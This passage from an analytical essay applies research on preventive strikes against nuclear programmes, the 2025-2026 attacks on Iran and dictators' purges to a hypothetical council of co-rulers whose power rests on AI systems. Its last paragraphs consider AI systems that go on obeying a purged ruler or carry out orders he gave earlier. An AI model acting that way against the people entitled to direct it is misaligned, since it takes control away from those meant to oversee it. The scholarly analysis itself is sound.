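| United States, 1994 | North Korea | A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis for a time |

Roughly one plan in six led to a peacetime strike. The true share is probably lower, because governments do not publish all the plans they drop. The North Korean case also fits the bargaining theory, since the target offered a concession and was not attacked.

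Fuhrmann and Kreps find no statistical evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation stops states from striking. Yet Fuhrmann reports that American officials worried about the military consequences of attacking China and North Korea, and that Indian leaders feared other countries would condemn them. Leaders may give such fears as respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. Or the fears may have mattered in too few cases to show up in a statistical test. Because there have been so few strikes, the lack of a measured effect is weak evidence that these fears do not matter.

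A strike does not always end the rival's rise, either. According to a brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, Iraq did not intend to make plutonium for weapons in the reactor that Israel bombed in 1981, and the bombing set off a much more determined effort to get nuclear weapons. By 1991 Iraq was close to succeeding. In Powell's model the winner of a fight takes everything for good, which fits the arrest of a co-ruler better than it fits an air raid.

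### When nobody knows who will get the weapon

Theories of these cases usually assume that everyone knows when power will shift, but *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) treats the timing as uncertain. In its model, each of two states has some chance of acquiring a new weapon in every period, and that chance is at least as high once the other state has it. War becomes more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and lasting.

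Their approach extends easily to the two rulers. Suppose ruler 1 would win a purge today with probability 0.4, and a breakthrough would raise this permanently to 0.8. A purge destroys a fifth of later revenue and the discount factor is 0.95, so ruler 2 can expect the equivalent of 9.6 years' revenue if it strikes now. If it waits, ruler 1 can credibly offer it at most all the revenue until the breakthrough and 0.36 of each year's revenue afterwards.

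| Chance of a breakthrough each year | Most that ruler 2 can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6 | Peace is possible |
| 23% | 9.6 | Ruler 2 is indifferent |
| 50% | 8.4 | Strike |

Ruler 2 acts on the odds, so it will sometimes strike when no breakthrough was near. If the chance of a breakthrough is 25 percent a year, it attacks, even though there is a 42 percent chance that none would have come for three years. It will also sometimes wait, only for the breakthrough to come sooner than expected. Bas and Coe think this is roughly what happened to President Truman. In June 1946 he wrote himself a note about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, but he left the Soviet nuclear programme alone, partly because his government expected it to take a long time. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

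Bas and Coe also qualify Fearon's claim that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack. The claim follows when power can shift in only one direction, but if either side may get the weapon first, fear of a future war can cause a war now.

Suppose two patient, evenly matched rulers are each seeking a breakthrough that would give them a 90 percent chance of winning a war, and ruler 1 has a 70 percent chance of getting there first. With d still at 0.2, ruler 2 can expect 0.40 of each year's revenue if it fights today. If the rulers would settle peacefully after the breakthrough, ruler 2 can expect up to 0.47 by waiting, so it waits. But if the leader would attack before the other could copy the breakthrough, ruler 2 can expect only 0.27 by waiting, so it strikes today.

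Bas and Coe illustrate their model with three histories chosen because they fit it, so these don't show how often new weapons cause wars. In early nineteenth-century New Zealand, Maori tribes that had just acquired muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe consider these wars preventive, since the next European ship might sell muskets to the other side. They also argue that Egypt's worry about Israel's nuclear programme helped cause the Six-Day War, though historians dispute this. Reiter counts the same war as preemptive. Both could be right if Egypt's fear of a future Israeli bomb helped make Israel fear an imminent attack.

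### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage implied, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States and its nuclear plants were scattered over many sites, some of them possibly secret. The forecast held for more than thirteen years, though the first reason no longer applied by the end of 2024, because Iran and Israel had attacked each other's territory directly that April and October. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed senior commanders, and nine days later the United States joined in with Operation Midnight Hammer. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a wider war, which the Americans called Operation Epic Fury.

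When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. His defence minister called the attack preemptive, but the argument was preventive, because it concerned what Iran would be able to do later. Many people disputed the premise, and the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. But Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, which shortened the time it would need to build one if it decided to.

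The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *Iran Rolls Out Offensive Strategy in Face of US Threat* (2026) that the alleged weapons programme was again the reason for the 2026 attack, and that Iran had always described its programme as peaceful. In *Israel must retain the right to strike Iran first* (2026), Zaki Shalom and Kobi Michael defend preventive action because hostile regimes have declared their intention to destroy Israel. Their case rests on Iran's intentions as well as its growing capability, so an account based only on shifting power would miss part of it.

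Israel also had an opportunity. Its air force had destroyed important parts of Iran's air defences in October 2024, and Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, had suffered heavy losses. A country that is temporarily weak but expected to recover is a rising power in the sense that matters here. This opportunity and the fear of a stronger Iran later would therefore both have given Israel reason to attack when it did.

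The attacks have not settled whether Iran will build a nuclear bomb. Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister, said in October 2025 that he would support building one if he could go back to the 1990s, as INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* reports. A year later the secretary of Iran's security council said the leadership was debating whether to keep its pre-war nuclear doctrine, according to *Nuclear deterrence* (2026) by PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Iranian officials have reason to exaggerate such a debate, since it may deter another attack.

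Iran has also turned towards preemption. In *Iran's Emerging "Offensive Doctrine" is Becoming Clearer*, Azizi describes officials signalling that preparations for an attack could be enough to provoke an Iranian response. An army spokesman called Iran's strike on an American base in Jordan on 17 July 2026 a preemptive operation. Stephen N R reports in *Israel was 'a step away' from attacking Iran* that Israeli security officials now fear their own preparations could provoke an Iranian strike. This resembles the sequence in which ruler 2's preventive motive gives ruler 1 a preemptive one. The evidence is imperfect because Iran adopted the doctrine after others had attacked it, whereas ruler 1 would have to act only on the expectation of an attack.

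### When dictators purge

The largest relevant study of dictatorships covers purges of soldiers and security chiefs. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) uses news reports on all 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. It counts a year as a purge year if the leader dismissed, replaced or demoted officers who were popular rivals, opposed his policies or had allegedly plotted against him. This happened in 320 of 3,200 years of rule, or one in ten.

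Sudduth argues that it would be reckless for dictators to purge when a coup is most likely, because the victims can strike back at once. In 1999, Pakistan's army overthrew Prime Minister Sharif within 17 hours after he dismissed its chief. Her model compares the officers' chance of a successful coup now with their chance later. If it is 0.2 now and would otherwise recover to 0.5, the dictator can weaken them until the later chance is also 0.2, and they still gain nothing by rebelling now. If their chance is higher now than it will be later, they rebel immediately, whatever he does.

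The data fit this. Sudduth estimated each leader's risk of losing power in a coup and compared it with the usual level in that country. Purges were more likely, and reached higher ranks, when the risk was below normal. Compared with other leaders, those who had come to power by coup faced a lower risk for about their first three years and purged more for about six. Leaving out purges of people tied to the previous government reduces the count only from 320 to 303, so these leaders were not just punishing the old regime's supporters.

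This suggests that the timing of dictators' purges depends more on opportunity than on immediate danger, but it does not rule out a preventive motive. In Sudduth's model, the dictator acts because the officers are weak now and will be stronger later, which makes him the declining ruler. However, the data do not measure how strong he expected a particular rival to become. A dictator who disliked a general but did not expect him to grow stronger would also choose a safe moment to dismiss him. The estimated risk is based on successful coups, so it may be low because earlier purges, or the fear of them, had already disarmed the plotters.

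Philip Roessler's *The Enemy Within* (2011) centres on the commitment problem. It studies ethnic groups in sub-Saharan African regimes whose leading figures jointly controlled the means of force. None of these leaders could be sure that the others would not use their share of it to seize power, so each took precautions that alarmed the rest. Roessler found that rulers were more likely to exclude the groups of the allies who had helped them to power than other groups in the government. Excluding a group made a coup by that group less likely but a civil war more likely.

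Roessler thinks new rulers exclude their allies because the danger of a coup is high, whereas Sudduth finds that the danger is unusually low just after a coup. They disagree partly over whether a low rate of coups means that the ruler was safe and took advantage of it, or that he was in danger and acted in time. Either way, the allies who helped seize power are at particular risk soon afterwards. The regimes Roessler studies are the closest in this literature to a council of co-rulers. The civil wars count towards d, the losses from fighting, which a clean arrest would seem to keep small.

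Rulers can often move officials to other posts, a milder option than purging them. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, studied autocratic cabinets from 1967 to 2020. In a typical year a ruler dismissed about one in seven top officials and moved about as many to other posts of similar rank. Dismissals were associated with a higher risk that the ruler would lose office, and reshuffles with a lower one. Secure rulers may have less need to dismiss people, which Baturo and Olar try to account for, but they accept that their data cannot prove cause and effect. In Belarus, President Lukashenko had eight heads of the security police between 1994 and 2020. One retired, and Lukashenko moved the other seven to posts such as defence minister, ambassador or head of a state company.

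### Applying the evidence to co-rulers

The direction of Bell and Johnson's result probably applies to co-rulers too, because it depends on expectations and the absence of an enforcer, conditions that co-rulers share with states. The timing may also be similar. Preventive conflict between states is more likely when the rising side starts out weak, and dictators carry out purges when the victims are least able to resist. Rulers 2 and 3 would then be most likely to act early, well before ruler 1's systems could match theirs.

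Partners also seem hard to find in both settings. In Fuhrmann's survey, Israel approached Iran about attacking Iraq in 1977, India sought a joint attack with Israel on Pakistan, and Libya looked to Iraq and the Soviet Union for help against Israel. None of these joint attacks took place. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran show that partners can agree, but the two countries were close allies, and neither government had to fear that the other would arrest its members afterwards.

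These rates do not carry over to co-rulers. States have attacked nuclear programmes in peacetime only a few times in more than eighty years, but they had to cross borders, risk a war and answer to foreign opinion. Ruler 2 may work in the same building as its rival. Co-rulers who came to power in a coup also meet two of the conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps associate with attacks, a violent past and the lack of democratic restraint. Both differences suggest that purges would be more frequent among co-rulers than strikes are among states. On the other hand, ruler 2 may well be killed if its purge fails, a risk that heads of government seldom face when they order a raid.

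Sudduth's figure of one year in ten is no better as an estimate. It covers dictators who dismissed subordinates for many reasons, and it averages over years when most of those subordinates were not gaining power quickly. The milder remedy in Baturo and Olar's study, moving a rival to another post, may not be available. Lukashenko could move a security chief to an embassy because the police stayed behind and obeyed the chief's successor. If ruler 1's AI systems obey only ruler 1, a new post would not reduce ruler 1's power unless ruler 1 also gave up control of them.

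Sudduth's model assumes that a purge weakens its victims slowly, because dismissed officers keep their followers for a while. With AI, a purged ruler could lose power immediately or keep it. If the other rulers can revoke ruler 1's access codes at the moment of arrest, ruler 1 will have no loyal forces left to reverse the dismissal, and the others need not wait for a time when ruler 1 is weak. But if the AI systems keep obeying ruler 1 after the arrest, or follow orders that ruler 1 gave in advance, even a well-timed arrest may start the fight it was meant to prevent.
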